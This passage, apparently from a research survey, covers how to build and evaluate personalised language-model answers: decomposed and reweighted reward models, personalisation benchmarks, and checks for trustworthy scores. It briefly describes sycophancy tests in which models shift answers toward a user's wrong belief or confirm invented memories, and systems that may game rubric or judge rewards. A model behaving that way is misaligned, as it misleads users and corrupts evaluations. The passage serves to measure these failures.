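The tester also needs a version with no description as a baseline. The question should have a settled answer, because a user's opinion can be useful evidence when the answer is uncertain. The descriptions must not change what is true for the user. Hypertension, for example, can change the right answer to "Is coffee good for you?" The question should be worded identically in every version, since wording alone can shift a model's answer. The tester should run each version several times to measure how much answers vary by chance.

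Before reading the answers, the tester should list the facts that a good answer needs. A grader who can't see the user descriptions can then check each answer's conclusion, its stated certainty and whether it includes those facts. Checking for the listed facts catches answers that contain nothing false but leave out what the user would rather not hear.

Refusals can also vary with the user. In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned usable ratings for only 59% of biography prompts, and it failed more often for conservative users. A tester who dropped the missing answers would overlook that difference.

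Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when the user states no belief, 90% when the user suggests the right answer and 60% when the user suggests a wrong one. The 30-point gap between right and wrong suggestions measures how strongly the model follows the user. Testing only right suggestions would have made this tendency look like an improvement in accuracy. If accuracy instead fell by the same amount after either kind of suggestion, the extra text would be a more likely cause than sycophancy.

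If the vocabulary and depth change but the conclusion and the necessary facts stay the same, the model may be tailoring its answer usefully. The tester still has to check whether beginners understand the simpler answer better.

To detect stereotyping, the tester can pair a group trait with a stated preference that is unusual for the group, as Liu and colleagues did. A retired farmer who asks for the technical version should get an answer as technical as an engineer would get for the same request. Assigning preferences to users at random breaks the link between groups and tastes more generally. People with different goals, such as building strength or losing weight, may need different exercise plans, but they should get the same account of what happens to unused muscle.

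An assistant with memory should also be tested on whether it confirms false memories. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about things the user never told the assistant. A tester could also have the user claim the assistant said last week that muscle turns into fat. The assistant should neither confirm a conversation it has no record of nor change its answer.

On political questions without a settled answer, the tester can compare the evidence and arguments that different users receive. A conservative and a liberal may reasonably get different examples, but each should see the strongest arguments on both sides. The model can help a user argue one side when asked, as long as it would cite the same facts for someone arguing the other.

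## Splitting a pooled reward into parts and weighting them for each user

Describing a user in the prompt works only for tastes that someone can put into words. Another approach is to learn several rewards from the pooled data, such as one for plain language and one for humour, and then weight them for each user based on a few of that user's own choices.

### Finding the axes

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this idea called Decomposed Reward Models. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent text. A reward model's last layer multiplies each number in an answer's embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. These weights define a direction, and answers whose embeddings lie further along it score higher. Luo and colleagues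 look for many such directions instead of the single one in an ordinary reward model.

The method starts with about 550,000 pooled comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each one, it subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen answer's. If embeddings had only two numbers, one for plainness and one for humour, a chosen answer at (3, 1) and a rejected one at (1, 2) would give a difference of (2, −1). Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and none of them has a label.

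Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, or axis, is used as a separate reward. Embeddings of 2,048 numbers yield 2,048 axes, and Luo and colleagues use the first 100.

This procedure makes little use of the raters' choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair would reverse all the differences but leave the axes unchanged. The axes therefore describe how the answers differ, and people may not care about some of those differences. The analysis also doesn't show which end of an axis people prefer, so both directions have to be considered.

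### Setting a user's weights

To set the weights, the system checks how well each axis predicts a few of the user's choices. The weight of axis i is

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_i is the average of −ln sigmoid(gap) over the user's comparisons, and the gap is how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one on that axis. Axes that predict the user's choices well have a small L and receive more weight.

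Suppose there are three axes, and a user compares two pairs of answers. Both times, the chosen answer scores two points higher on plain language, the same on humour and two points lower on length.

| | Plain language | Humour | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in both comparisons | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| L | 0.127 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| exp(−L) | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Weight | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The system then scores a new pair, in which one answer is a point higher on plain language but a point lower on both humour and length. That answer would lose by 0.33 points with equal weights, but it wins by 0.17 with this user's weights.

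Length still has a small positive weight, even though the user chose the shorter answer twice. The formula can't produce negative weights, so the system can reward brevity only if the list also includes the reversed length axis.

The formula comes from HyRe, which *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduced. HyRe trains many reward heads, or final layers, on the same pooled data and reweights them using one to five labelled examples. It adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so consistent choices keep shifting the weights. After ten choices like those in the example, adding would give plain language a weight of more than 0.99, while averaging would still give it 0.59. Lee and colleagues also found that counting each head's wrong predictions worked better than the logarithmic loss that Luo and colleagues use, because a single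 mislabelled comparison can almost eliminate a good head under that loss.

Reweighting can only combine what the heads have already learned. When Lee and colleagues adapted an ensemble to data that rewarded harmlessness, its accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fully retrained on such data reached 73.3%. Adapting the ensemble therefore closed about 30% of the gap, and it closed about the same share for helpfulness.

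### How well the axes work

Luo and colleagues first tested each axis separately on five qualities of text, using categories from the preference reversal dataset, in which a written criterion determines the better answer. With Gemma 2B, a small reward model, an ordinary single reward picked the more user-friendly answer 50.6% of the time, and the best of the 100 axes did so 79.8% of the time. For humour, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 96.4%, but for scientific rigour it stayed at 88.1%.

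The researchers picked the best axis for each category after seeing the test scores, which probably inflated these figures. Each category has just over 80 pairs. If 100 axes ranked 80 pairs at random, the best would be right about 64% of the time, so luck alone can't explain 79.8%. The categories also describe qualities of text, not people. A real user may want humour in one answer and rigour in the next, and may not choose consistently.

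In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used five comparisons from each category to weight all 100 axes, instead of picking the best axis by its test score. They repeated this with 20 different sets of comparisons. The table shows average accuracy across the five categories.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Trained heads, reweighted | 72.1% | 83.2% |
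| Random directions (uniform), reweighted | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random directions (Gaussian), reweighted | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Decomposed Reward Models | 90.0% | 93.1% |

Decomposed Reward Models did best with both models, but random directions achieved much of the gain. With Gemma, one set of random directions produced 13 of the 19 points. These directions contain nothing learned from the pooled comparisons, so most of the improvement must have come from the five examples and what the embeddings already represented. The trained heads hardly improved, and their results were the same for all 20 sets of examples, which suggests that the heads had become nearly identical.

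Luo and colleagues used 15 comparisons per category on RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4% with Gemma, but only from 87.1% to 88.5% with Llama. The results were unstable with only three comparisons.

### Rating one attribute at a time

A developer can choose the axes in advance instead of searching for them, and ask raters about each one separately. A rater might judge which answer is clearer, then which is more detailed. Shapira, Xiong and Singh note that comparing answers on one objective is easier than comparing them overall (*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary of research at Carnegie Mellon University).

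Such ratings are well suited to pooling because two raters who disagree about whether detail is good may still agree on which answer has more of it. They then disagree only about the weights, which the developer can set later for each user. But Luo and colleagues point out that detailed human ratings are expensive and that ratings from GPT models can introduce bias. The developer also has to guess which attributes will matter to users.

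In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used this approach to train separate policies. They chose three attributes (expertise, informativeness and style) and defined two opposite preferences for each, such as answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student. GPT-4 compared answers to 10,000 prompts according to one preference at a time. They trained one policy for each of the six preferences, then averaged the parameters of the three policies that matched a user's preferences. The six policies covered eight combinations of preferences. With ten attributes, 20 policies would cover 1,024. Users state their preferences directly, so they don't have to compare answers.

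In human evaluations, the merged policies beat the original model prompted with the preferences in 62.5% of comparisons, excluding ties. But they won only 43.8% against a single policy trained to follow all eight preference combinations from the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged policies won 53.0% against that single policy. The models are now old, but the human result suggests that when users can describe what they want, one policy trained to follow such descriptions may work at least as well as several merged ones.

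### Learning a set of rewards from anonymous votes

If each pair of answers has several anonymous votes, a developer can look for a weighted set of reward functions whose disagreements match the raters'. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) presents this method. In the paper, a set is calibrated if, for every pair, the functions that score an answer higher have a share of the total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer, functions with 60% of the total weight should score it higher.

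Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers build an approximate one. They train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each further one on the errors that remain, adjusting all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward functions matched the vote shares better than any single function could.

The comparison favours the sets, though, because it treats a single function as predicting only which answer wins. If raters split 60/40, it predicts 100% for one answer and is wrong by 40 points. A single ordinary Bradley-Terry model could predict 60%, so matching the shares doesn't show that the functions in a set represent different kinds of people.

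Many different sets of reward functions can match the same votes. Suppose raters split evenly between blunt and qualified answers, and also between short and long ones. One calibrated set contains a function that rewards blunt, short answers and another that rewards qualified, long ones. A second set contains a function that rewards blunt, long answers and another that rewards qualified, short ones. A user who asks for bluntness would get short answers from the first set and long answers from the second, and the votes provide no basis for choosing between the sets. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to find a set that fits the votes.

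Their method also doesn't determine which function suits a new user. They suggest showing answers from several policies, choosing a policy at random, or using the one that best matches a preference the user has stated. The method therefore works without learning from the user's choices.

### Keeping each person's choices together

A developer who knows which choices came from the same person can learn which tastes go together. The ratings are then no longer pooled, but the weights are easier to learn.

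*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that trains an encoder to summarise several of a person's choices as a short list of numbers. The reward model receives this summary along with each answer, so it can adapt to a new user from two to eight choices without retraining. With two simulated users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, accuracy rose from 49.8% for a pooled model to 74.8%. The data included only comparisons on which the users disagreed, so the pooled model could do no better than chance. With four simulated users, the gain was smaller, from 53.5% to 61.5%.

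*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a few typical preferences from everyone's data and represents each person as a weighted mix of them. For a new user, it has to learn only the weights. With 10 comparisons per new user, it predicted their choices with 91.6% accuracy, and with 20 it did about as well for new users as for those in the training data. The users were simulated and differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries, which is an easy difference to detect.

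*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces P-RLHF, which learns a separate representation for each rater's ID. This works for people whose ratings were in the training data, but everyone else gets a generic representation, supplemented by any text that describes them. In the PAL experiment, P-RLHF scored about 55% on new users, the same as a pooled model.

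A system can also learn across users without recognising anyone who returns. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulates a tutoring service where each student asks 24 questions and then leaves. For each question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as worked examples or a concise cheat sheet, and the student chooses between the two answers. The method, CODuel, uses completed sessions to estimate how preferences vary in the population. It begins with that estimate for each new student and updates it after every choice. The developer only needs to know which choices belong to the same session.

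Scores ranged from 0, for showing random styles, to 100, for always showing the student's two best styles. CODuel scored 44–48 on three groups of new students. Learning about each student from scratch scored 27–30, and a method that pooled everyone's choices scored 17–34. Pooling did better than starting from scratch on the two more varied groups, so 24 choices may be too few to learn a person's tastes without other people's data.

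Data from earlier users can also make the system perform worse. In a simulated population with no shared pattern of preferences, CODuel did 13% worse than starting from scratch unless it first checked that earlier sessions helped predict later ones. All the main results come from language models simulating students. Two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons, and the model's choices matched each researcher's slightly more often (73–74%) than the researchers' choices matched each other (70%).

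The methods differ in what they need for training and from each new user:

| Method | Training data | Needed from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Models | Pooled comparisons | 5–15 choices |
| HyRe | Pooled comparisons | 1–5 choices |
| Personalized Soups | Comparisons for each attribute | Stated preferences, no choices |
| Calibrated set of rewards | Several anonymous votes per pair | No choices, but someone must pick a function |
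| CODuel | Choices grouped by session | Up to 24 choices, learning from the first |
| Variational preference learning | Choices grouped by person | 2–8 choices |
| PAL | Choices grouped by person | 10–20 choices |
| P-RLHF | Choices with rater IDs | Ratings in the training data, or a description |

### Whether personal weights help real people

Most of these results come from simulated users or text categories. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested personal weights on real raters from PRISM and Community Alignment. They split each person's reward into a direction shared by everyone and a personal adjustment, so they could measure the adjustment's contribution by removing it.

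On Community Alignment, where the 200 raters had a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adjustments learned for 60 new people from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each were no more accurate than the shared direction alone, and with five comparisons accuracy fell by 1.2 points. For these people, the shared direction alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the original reward model.

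The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. With simulated users who had opposing preferences, each user's own direction was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a shared one. The method also recovered opposing preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted in the PRISM data. They caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that the method can't detect. The embeddings came from a single reward model, and another model might represent personal differences better.

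Some of the earlier evidence for personal weights came from a formatting error. LoRe, a similar method from 2025, appeared to predict about 98% of unseen choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code had formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, but left chosen answers as plain text, so the model could tell them apart by punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

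Li and colleagues reported better results for P-RLHF on PRISM, where its answers won 62–66% of comparisons against a model trained on pooled ratings. But GPT-4o judged the answers while playing the role of the users, and the researchers counted ties as wins for both sides. The test covered only 76 prompts from 20 people. Ten of them had no ratings in the training data, so the method could not have learned their tastes from ratings.

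Pooled data can therefore supply axes along which answers differ, but each user's weights have to come from that user, through choices or a stated preference. Five choices can be enough to identify one pronounced preference, such as a liking for humour, but in the test on real raters, even 50 gave no benefit. Before asking users for comparisons, a developer should check with real people that personal weights predict choices better than one shared set.

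## Measuring personalisation when no user's own ratings exist

A developer without ratings from the eventual users has to test answers on stand-ins, such as an invented persona, a reward model or a sample of a user's writing. Each stand-in relies on an assumption about what the user wants, so the score is only as accurate as that assumption.

### A persona given to an LLM judge

The cheapest substitute for a user's own ratings is an LLM judge, a language model that compares answers. The tester gives it a description of the user, the question and two answers in random order, one of them from the personalised system, and asks which answer the user would prefer. The score is the share of comparisons that the personalised system wins.

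This assumes that the judge can work out the person's choices from the description. With a description like "prefers short answers", the judge has little to infer and mostly checks whether the system followed an instruction. With one like "a retired farmer", the judge has to guess nearly all of the person's tastes and may rely on stereotypes.

More information about the user doesn't always help. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, gave a large Qwen model samples of users' writing and asked it to score new texts from 1 to 5 for how well they matched each user's preferences. Its scores were reasonable for Amazon reviews, but it scored some generic model outputs above the user's real Reddit post and barely distinguished personalised news headlines from generic ones.

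Developers also use persona judges to produce training data. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a system that rewrites fact-checking explanations for different readers. Language models given reader profiles choose between explanations, and the system trains on their choices, which saves the cost of asking people. If a developer then tests such a system with a similar judge, a high score may only show that the system has learned which explanations such judges choose for each profile.

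### Reward models as simulated users

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, argue that personas produce preferences that are too uniform. They build simulated users from ten public reward models instead. Each user has a set of random weights, and scores answer y to prompt x as

R(x, y) = w1 · RM1(x, y) + w2 · RM2(x, y) + … + w10 · RM10(x, y)

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is very small, nearly all of each user's weight falls on one reward model. When α is large, every user weights the reward models almost equally, so their tastes are nearly the same.

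The dataset contains 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight answers from strong 2024 models, so that users could reasonably differ over which was best. To test a system, the researchers show it a few of a simulated user's past choices, have it answer a new prompt, and score the answer with that user's formula. They report the average reward and how often the answer beats GPT-4o's.

These users disagree more than personas. Among 1,000 of them, one answer won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts, compared with about 90% for 500 personas. But the researchers tested the personas by adding them to the prompt of a single ordinary reward model, so some of the agreement among the personas may come from that model's difficulty in using them.

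Zollo and colleagues also compared the simulated population with real Americans' answers to opinion surveys. It scored 0.839 for representativeness, where 1 is a perfect match, higher than any language model in the study that introduced the measure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure compares the spread of answers in two populations without assessing individuals, and because high scores are easy to get. For the main demographic groups, the simulated users scored 0.81 to 0.84, while ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.79 to 0.83.

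Simulating users this way assumes that people's tastes are blends of existing reward models. Each model represents some average taste, and the weights can't be negative, so if all ten prefer a detailed answer to a terse one, no simulated user can prefer the terse one. Zollo and colleagues offer their simulated users as a difficult test bed for developing methods, and don't claim that these users closely resemble people.

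Even within the test bed, a higher reward doesn't prove that a system has personalised its answers. In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3 8B some of a user's least favourite answers, labelled as favourites. The model's answers still earned more reward than when it had no examples, probably because, as the researchers note, the examples came from stronger models and could improve its writing for any user.

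### Text the user has written

Real people's writing is another source of evidence. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) collects seven tasks in which a model is given a person's past work and has to predict something new from that person. Three are classification tasks, such as predicting the star rating of a review. In the other four, the model writes a news headline, the title of a research article, an email subject line or a tweet.

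The text tasks use ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the model's words and the person's own. If someone gave an email the subject "Lunch on Friday" and the model suggests "Friday lunch plan", the two subjects share two of their three words, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 0.67. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps, is only 0.33. "Team meal this week" would score zero on both, although the writer might have been just as happy with it.

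With a small fine-tuned model, adding relevant items from the person's past emails raised ROUGE-1 for subject lines from 0.379 to 0.587. But adding a random item from any user's history raised it to 0.473, so nearly half the gain didn't depend on using that person's own emails. The gains were smaller for headlines (0.153 to 0.186) and tweets (0.509 to 0.528).

Overlap can also fall as models improve. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) reports that ROUGE-1 for research titles dropped from 0.455 to 0.304 as Qwen models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But on the review task, the largest model predicted people's star ratings with an average error of 0.36 stars, compared with 0.53 for the smallest. The larger model probably worded its titles differently rather than understanding researchers less well.

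LaMP assumes that people want the model to produce what they would have written. This is plausible when the model drafts an email in someone's name, but much less so when the person asks a question, because people don't necessarily like to read the kind of text they write. A doctor who writes terse notes to colleagues may want a patient, detailed explanation of a tax form.

### Rubrics from a user's posts

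*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) addresses this weakness by testing answers to questions. Its data comes from StackExchange, a group of websites where people post a short question as a title and explain underneath what they need. The model gets the title and some of the person's earlier posts, but not the explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro turns the explanation into a rubric, a list of about five points the person wants an answer to cover.

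A second language model then scores each point 0 (missing), 1 (partly covered) or 2 (well covered). The final score is the average of these scores divided by 2, so an answer that scores 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 on five points gets 0.5.

This stand-in has a firmer basis than a persona because the points come from the person who asked. On a sample of 100 questions, human annotators rated the extracted points 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the explanation. Salemi and Zamani decided against using the answer the person had marked as accepted, because people see only a few of the possible answers. Answers written using earlier posts scored up to 39% higher than answers written without them.

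However, most of the rubric covers what the person needed on one occasion. Someone who asks how to clean a leather jacket may explain that it is suede and that the stain is red wine. These details matter a great deal to the answer, but they aren't lasting tastes, and earlier posts may give no hint of them. LaMP-QA therefore partly measures how well a system guesses details that a real assistant could ask for.

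The score also measures what an answer includes but not how the person experiences it, so a long, tedious answer can score well by covering every point. This matters more when developers use rubrics for training as well as testing. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) runs all its experiments on LaMP-QA, and one of the methods it compares is trained with a reward based partly on rubric scores. A system trained this way might learn what each user cares about or just learn to mention more things to everyone.

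When users haven't written down what they want, a model can try to infer a rubric. Qiu and colleagues train a Qwen model to read several of a person's texts and write criteria that a text either meets or fails. They keep only the criteria that all the sample texts meet. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when the person's next real text scores higher on its criteria than other models' imitations do. In the final test, a text passes only if it meets every criterion.

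For Amazon reviews, the version of the method with the widest margin passed 93.1% of real texts and 27.2% of texts from a model given no information about the person. The best imitations passed 90.5% of the time. The gap between real texts and the best imitations was 7.8 percentage points for Reddit posts and 1.8 for headlines. These small gaps could mean that the imitations are good or that the criteria are too loose to detect poor ones. Like LaMP, the method also assumes that a person's writing habits are evidence of what they would like a model to write.

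### Answers written with and without behaviour logs

An assistant in a shopping or travel app may have no writing to learn from, but it has a record of what the user has bought and booked. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such records. The benchmark has 150 synthetic users, each with 12 weeks of activity and two questions. The researchers used anonymised logs from a commercial service to make the activity realistic, then removed the real records.

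For each question, a model writes one answer with the logs and one without. GPT-5.1 receives both in random order, without being told which is which, and scores each from 1 to 5 on two qualities. Coverage is how fully the answer meets the user's particular needs, and depth is how far it reasons from the user's data. A generic answer scores 2. An answer that mentions the user's data but gives the advice anyone would get scores 3, and one whose advice would change for a different user scores 4. An answer that combines several pieces of evidence scores 5.

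In one case, a user asks for boarding advice at 6:42 am. The user's logs include an 8:35 flight, a can of sunscreen spray bought at the airport 24 minutes earlier and a night in a child-themed hotel room. The generic answer recommends arriving two hours early. The personalised answer, which scores 5 on both qualities, warns that the spray may exceed the liquid limit, recommends going through security now and adds advice on travelling with children.

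Without logs, the 19 models' average scores ranged from 1.81 to 2.27. With full logs, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, rising from 2.25 to 3.90. When the researchers supplied only the relevant records, Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 4.07. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did not improve with the full logs.

These gains show that most of the models used the logs, but the test almost guarantees a gain for any model that does. The rubric lists facts that appear only in the logs, so an answer written without the logs can't include them. The judge can also guess from a mention of the 8:35 flight which answer had the logs. And the researchers first decided what personal information would improve a generic answer, then found or created records that contained it, whereas in real use the logs will often contain nothing relevant.

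Without users' own ratings, this method assumes that using relevant personal facts serves the user. Real people don't always agree. In the earlier study of assistant memories, they tended to prefer answers without memories when the prompt told models to use them whenever possible. Zhang and colleagues partly account for this with a separate privacy score. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model with full logs, scored below the middle of that scale because it tended to reveal too much of the personal information it had. Three human annotators checked 40 answers and agreed with the judge's personalisation rankings 76.6% of the time, but because the users are fictional, the annotators were also judging on someone else's behalf.

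### Votes from people who send similar prompts

A last substitute for the user's own ratings is real votes cast by other people. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on votes from Chatbot Arena to predict a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot on any given prompt. These scores give a prediction of how often one chatbot would beat another on that prompt.

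A tester can rank chatbots for one user by combining the predictions for the prompts that user sends. Suppose chatbot A is expected to win 60% of votes against chatbot B on coding prompts but only 30% on poems. If the website receives equal numbers of each, A wins 45% overall and ranks below B. For a user whose prompts are 80% coding and 20% poems, A's expected win rate is 54%, so A ranks first.

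As in the Pell Grant example, the ranking can change with the prompt even though the votes are pooled. The method assumes that the user shares the tastes of people who send similar prompts. Two programmers who send identical prompts get identical rankings, even if one wants only code and the other wants every line explained. The method rates chatbots, so it can help a developer choose which one should answer, but it can't show whether a particular answer suits the user.

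### How the stand-ins compare

| Stand-in | Needed from the user | Score | Assumption in place of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona given to an LLM judge | A description, often invented | Share of comparisons won | The judge can infer the person's choices |
| Blend of reward models | Nothing | Reward, or wins against a fixed model | Tastes are blends of existing reward models |
| Text the user wrote | Past texts and one held back for the test | Word overlap with the held-back text | People want what they would have written |
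| Rubric from the user's post | A detailed question and earlier posts | Share of the listed points covered | Covering the points makes a good answer |
| Rubric learned from writing | Several texts | Share of texts that meet all criteria | Writing habits are preferences |
| Answers with and without logs | Records of behaviour | 1–5 for coverage and depth | Using relevant facts serves the user |
| Votes on similar prompts | The prompts they send | Predicted win rate of each chatbot | People with similar prompts have similar tastes |

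### What 75.94% accuracy means

The stand-ins so far mostly score a system's answers, but a developer may also want to know whether a reward model can recognise which answer suits a particular person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test for this from the 2,830 questions in LaMP-QA's test set. They report that the best model reached only 75.94% accuracy, and conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation. However, the models had no information about the user in the main test, which limits what the figure shows about personalisation.

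Each question comes with two answers of up to 100 words each. According to the paper's main text, Gemini 3 Flash wrote both, although an appendix names a Qwen model. Both prompts included the question and the person's earlier posts. The prompt for the "chosen" answer also listed the points the person wanted covered. The prompt for the "rejected" answer listed the same points as things the person did not expect to see, with an instruction to avoid them. A reward model is correct if it rates the chosen answer higher.

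Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers in each pair to differ only in how well they suited the person. Five annotators divided up the pairs and scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers rewrote answers that the annotators found unsatisfactory, in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The final scores, averaged over all 2,830 pairs, were as follows.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
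|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 | 0.31 |
| Relevance to the question | 4.98 | 4.55 | 0.43 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 | 0.53 |
| Fit with the person's rubric | 4.89 | 1.46 | 3.42 |

The chosen and rejected answers differ most in fit with the rubric, as intended. But the rejected answers are also worse in the other three respects, so the paper's claim that the pairs differ exclusively in personal fit is too strong. A reward model can often identify the chosen answer by its better general quality.

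It can succeed only this way in the main test, where it sees the question and the answers but not the earlier posts. On Pitis and colleagues' reversed pairs, a model without the context could do no better than chance, because each answer was right in one of the two contexts. In Personalized RewardBench, however, each question belongs to one person, and nobody wants the rejected answer. Accuracy without a profile therefore measures how often the answer that suits the person also looks better to a judge who knows nothing about them.

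By that measure, most models did fairly well. Gemini 3 Flash's 75.94% is for lifestyle questions, its best topic, and its accuracy over the whole test was 74.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%, depending on the topic, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. A model would score about 75% if it could identify the preferred answer by general quality in half of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The helpfulness scores are compatible with this, since a gap of about half a point would arise if half of the rejected answers lost one point each, but we can't tell from the published averages whether that happened.

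Ma and colleagues similarly attribute the above-chance results to a partial overlap between what the person wants and what most people value, such as clear structure and practical advice. Their example suggests that the overlap can be large. A student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", and one point in the rubric is communication with the supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation. The rejected one suggests changing the research topic and never says whether to tell the supervisor, so a reader who knows nothing about the student can still see which one answers the question.

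They also checked whether style gave the chosen answers away. Simple classifiers that saw only common function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, were right 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but it is well above chance and close to the scores of several reward models. Their other check is more reassuring. When they paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points. (The accuracies before paraphrasing differ from those in the main results by up to 6.5 points, so the check isn't as precise as it looks.)

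To estimate the highest possible score, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the true rubric, and it was right 98–99% of the time. They attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to genuinely personal preference. Part of it surely is, but the rubric comes from the hidden explanation of the current question, and that information may not be in any profile. With only the earlier posts, even a perfect reward model might fall well short of 98%.

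The effect of a profile is therefore the more informative result, and it was small and inconsistent. Pasting earlier posts into the prompt lowered the accuracy of existing reward models, which had not trained on such input. Accuracy improved when a separate model first used the posts to predict the rubric, and was often higher than without a profile.

Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalised reward model, with and without a summary of the user. With Llama 3.1 8B, the summary improved 12 of 15 results and raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points. With Llama 3.2 3B, it improved only 5 of 15 and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points. The highest score, 71.15%, came from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model without the summary. An appendix states that some of the versions labelled "without profile" still received other information about the user, so the comparison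 doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding user information.

Accuracy on the benchmark also only weakly predicts which reward model will produce better answers. The researchers used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small policy, and separately to tune that policy, then scored the results against the rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for tuning. Both figures were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate of the six reward models, at 55%, came second in both experiments.

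A developer who uses this benchmark should run each reward model with and without the profile and report the difference. It would also help to add pairs in which the user prefers the answer that most people like less, because a model that follows the majority will tend to get these wrong. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues looked for people whose choice of answer went against the community's, and used these disagreements to identify six factors for scoring personalised answers.

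### Which stand-in suits which claim

The natural way to test whether a system writes in a user's style is to compare its drafts with the user's own texts. Learned rubrics are better than word overlap for this comparison, because a draft can sound like someone without repeating their words. Neither method can show which style the person likes to read. If users have stated that preference, a tester can check directly whether answers follow it by measuring length or reading level, or by asking an LLM judge.

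Rubrics suit factual constraints, such as a food allergy, a budget or a flight at 8:35. The tester should take the constraints from the user's own words or records and count wrong assumptions as well as constraints met. LUNAR gives its top score for inferences drawn from several records, and these can be mistaken. For example, the traveller in the child-themed room may have taken the last room available.

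Claims about values are the hardest to support without users' own ratings. An LLM judge given only someone's age and politics will apply the values typical of their group. A blend of reward models can test whether a method copes with conflicting tastes, but it doesn't represent anyone's convictions. If users have stated their values, a judge can check whether an answer respects those values, and the test should include people whose views are unusual for their group. If users haven't stated their values, the best available evidence comes from cases where a person is known to have disagreed with the majority.

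No substitute for a user's own ratings can establish overall satisfaction, because that depends on how the person weighs style, facts and values against one another. Other people's votes on similar prompts come closest, because the voters have read whole answers, and such votes are a reasonable basis for choosing a chatbot for someone who mostly writes code. But they only show what people who send such prompts prefer on average. To claim that users are more satisfied with personalised answers, a developer has to show some of those users answers with and without personalisation and ask which they prefer.

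## Testing whether a personalisation score can be trusted

Asking users to compare answers takes time and money. Some useful checks need no people, and a developer should run them first, because a system that fails them isn't ready for a user study.

### Swapping the profiles

Suppose a system writes one answer for Ana, a beginner, and another for Ben, an engineer. An LLM judge reads each user's profile and scores the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer gets 8 and a generic answer gets 5, so personalisation seems to be worth 3 points. The developer then swaps the profiles, so the judge scores Ana's answer for Ben and Ben's answer for Ana.

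| | Scored for Ana | Scored for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written for Ana | 8 | 7 |
| Answer written for Ben | 7 | 8 |
| Generic answer | 5 | 5 |

Both answers still score 7 when judged against the wrong profile, so only 1 of the 3 points depends on matching the answer to the person. The other 2 may come from extra detail or a warmer tone.

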